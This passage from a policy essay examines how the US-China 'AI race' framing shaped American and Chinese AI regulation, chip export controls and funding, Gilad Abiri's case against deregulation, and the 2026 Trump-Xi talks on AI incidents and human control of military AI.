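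Later models have supported his objection. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to Anthropic, those thresholds would have excluded most of the Claude models released in 2026.

It is hard to say how much the talk of China contributed to the veto. Newsom also had to consider the companies' importance to California's economy, which would have mattered even without Chinese competition. The race did not stop him from signing Senate Bill 53 a year later. That law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not make them run particular tests. Opponents of the vetoed bill may therefore still have got part of what they wanted.

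The companies and their allies then tried to stop the states from regulating AI at all. Transformer quotes the head of the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, who argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow American innovation and let China surge ahead. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without the ban. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

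The Senate rejected the federal ban on state AI laws almost unanimously, although the race framing was at its strongest in this case, with the backing of a president, a majority in the House and much of the industry. Republicans who believe in states' rights disliked the ban, and some senators wanted to keep state laws that protect children or musicians. Senators of both parties had talked about beating China for years, so the vote did not mean that they rejected the idea of a race.

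In December 2025, Trump tried an executive order instead. He again described a race for supremacy, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 and laws like it stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

### Chinese money and Chinese chips

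Chinese officials also gave rivalry as a reason for spending, alongside economic growth and an ageing population. It is harder to tell how much American policy added to that spending.

China's government has financed the country's chip industry through a series of national funds. The first, in 2014, had about 139 billion yuan, and the second, in 2019, had about 204 billion. The third, in May 2024, had 344 billion, roughly as much as the first two combined.

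China was funding its own chip industry eight years before the American controls of 2022, so the controls did not start the effort. The jump in 2024 is consistent with the controls having strengthened it. But the fund had also grown in 2019, after Washington restricted sales to Huawei for reasons that had little to do with AI, and the industry may have become more expensive to support. The controls probably sped up a policy that already existed.

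Chinese companies have changed their behaviour more clearly than the government has. Before 2022 they had little reason to buy an inferior Chinese chip when they could order from Nvidia. The export controls drove customers to Huawei, and each American reversal gave them more reason to stay. A company that designs its data centre around Nvidia's H20 in March and loses access in April will be wary of the H200. This distrust comes more from the reversals than from the strictness of the rules, and both supporters and opponents of controls have reason to regret it.

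China restricted rare earths that American factories needed, much as the United States had restricted chips, and then traded some of the restrictions away. This looks like a security dilemma, but it was also ordinary bargaining over trade. The two governments were able to settle it, at least for a time, which would have been harder in an arms race driven purely by fear.

### Binding rules in China

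China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, two months before Biden signed his executive order on AI. David Sacks complained that the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", though China had already done so.

The measures apply to services offered to the Chinese public. Providers have to use lawfully obtained training data and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, its provider also has to pass a security assessment and register the algorithm. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and with hidden data in the file. American companies face no comparable federal rules.

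In the three years after these rules took effect, Chinese developers closed about four-fifths of their gap with the best American model on Epoch AI's index. This refutes the claim that a country with binding AI rules must fall behind.

China's experience does not show that regulation has no effect on AI progress, because Chinese companies might have caught up faster without it. The regulators also took care not to get in the way of research. An early draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was accurate, but the final version requires only effective steps to improve its accuracy. Models that companies develop but do not offer to the public are exempt. The main burden is political censorship, which the Communist Party would want whatever happened to the AI industry, and which has little to do with whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. An American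 law that delayed every frontier model by six months of testing would be a different kind of rule, so China's experience is weak evidence about its effects.

Regulation can be part of the competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argues that Beijing used its crackdown on internet companies to push them from shopping and games towards core technologies such as AI and driverless cars. If so, Americans who assume that every rule slows companies down will misread what Chinese regulators are doing.

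China has hesitated as well. The State Council listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The announcement does not have the force of law, and nobody outside the government knows how strict the standards will be. But the government promised more regulation when China's best models were within a few months of the American ones, which it would not have done if it believed regulation would lose it the race.

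### Whether deregulation defeats its own purpose

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri has made the fullest case against loosening AI rules to win the race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he accepts that AI raises real national security questions and that countries compete over it. But he rejects what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri teaches at Peking University, which may make some readers suspicious, but his argument rests on American interests and can be judged independently of his employer.

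Abiri thinks the belief in deregulation depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects. The first is that a lead gained through deregulation will last. The second is that regulation slows innovation enough to matter. The third is that the country will be safer overall after giving up its safeguards.

Abiri's evidence against the first is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. But these are percentages of Arena scores, whose zero point is arbitrary. Measured in time, the American lead has averaged about seven months since 2023, and it has lasted because American companies renew it with each new model. A defender of deregulation can therefore argue that keeping the lead justifies the drawbacks of deregulation year after year. Abiri would have to answer that a seven-month lead is too small to justify them, which depends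 on what one could do with those months.

On the second assumption, Abiri argues that good rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage invention. He compares AI with cars, where environmental standards helped to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. He cites a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could promote innovation in cleaner technologies. Rules encourage the kind of invention they reward, so AI safety rules might produce better safety methods, which would be valuable, without producing more capable models or necessarily putting a country ahead.

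Abiri also thinks that investment flows towards regulated markets, but the AI industry is a poor example of this. In 2025 American companies received far more private investment than Chinese ones, although the US federal government was removing rules and China had binding ones. A lack of rules was therefore not keeping investors away, though this does not show that light regulation attracted them, because the United States already had the leading companies and the deepest capital markets.

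The American record cannot show how much regulation slows AI development, because there was so little regulation to remove. Biden's executive order mainly required reports. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the American lead on Epoch's index grew that year, then shrank in 2026. New models from both countries explain these changes better than the revocation, which preceded both the rise and the fall.

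Abiri's most important reply is to the third assumption. He argues that in the near term, deregulation leaves a country open to cyberattacks and mass-produced false information. Later, models could help small groups make biological weapons. In the long term, companies racing to build AGI might deploy systems that nobody can control. Each of these would endanger the country that dropped its safeguards as well as its rivals.

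Abiri's first point weakens this one. If AI abilities spread within months, American rules on American models will not keep a dangerous ability from criminals for long, because criminals can download a Chinese model with the same ability, and its protections, like Kimi K3's, may not stop them. Supporters of speed will say this is why American defenders need the best models first.

The objection doesn't apply to every safeguard. DNA companies can screen their orders whichever model the customer used, and a power company can repair its software before anyone attacks. Rules for developers still matter for loss of control, since the first uncontrollable system will probably come from a company at the frontier, and most of those are American. Rules that apply only to American models are least effective against misuse of abilities that are already widespread.

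The word "mutually" in Abiri's title fits the evidence less well than the rest of the title does. He describes each country dropping its rules because the others do. The United States has come close to doing so at the federal level, and at the 2025 Paris summit Vice President JD Vance warned other governments that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. China softened its drafts and put off a general law, but kept adding binding rules. Most of the regulation given up so far has been American, and much of that was rules Congress never passed.

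### Talks between the two governments

Race talk did not make cooperation impossible, since the Trump administration still discussed AI with China. In the spring of 2026 it had seemed likely to refuse. Transformer reports that conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing on a panel with two Chinese scientists, and that Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Within months Bessent was leading the talks with Beijing.

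Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, but the summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not machines far more capable than people.

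According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He told an audience in New York that the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The same report says Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

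Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Bessent, whose department had helped to write the rule, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to always keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But this is Bessent's account from a television interview, and he said the ban on autonomy applied to "major military actions", which leaves room for argument about what counts as major. He did not describe any way for either country to check what the other's weapons do.

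The two presidents did not agree on rules for AI itself. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent saw no conflict between the military agreement and the AI race. He added that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models that attackers were already using.

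Race framing has not prevented talks, so the strongest version of the critics' claim is wrong. The record fits a weaker version, that the framing has limited how far the talks go. The two governments have agreed to warn each other of accidents, compare testing methods and keep people involved in the use of force, none of which requires either to build AI more slowly. Trump gave American leadership as his reason for not going further in September. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariffs and a trade truce to settle.
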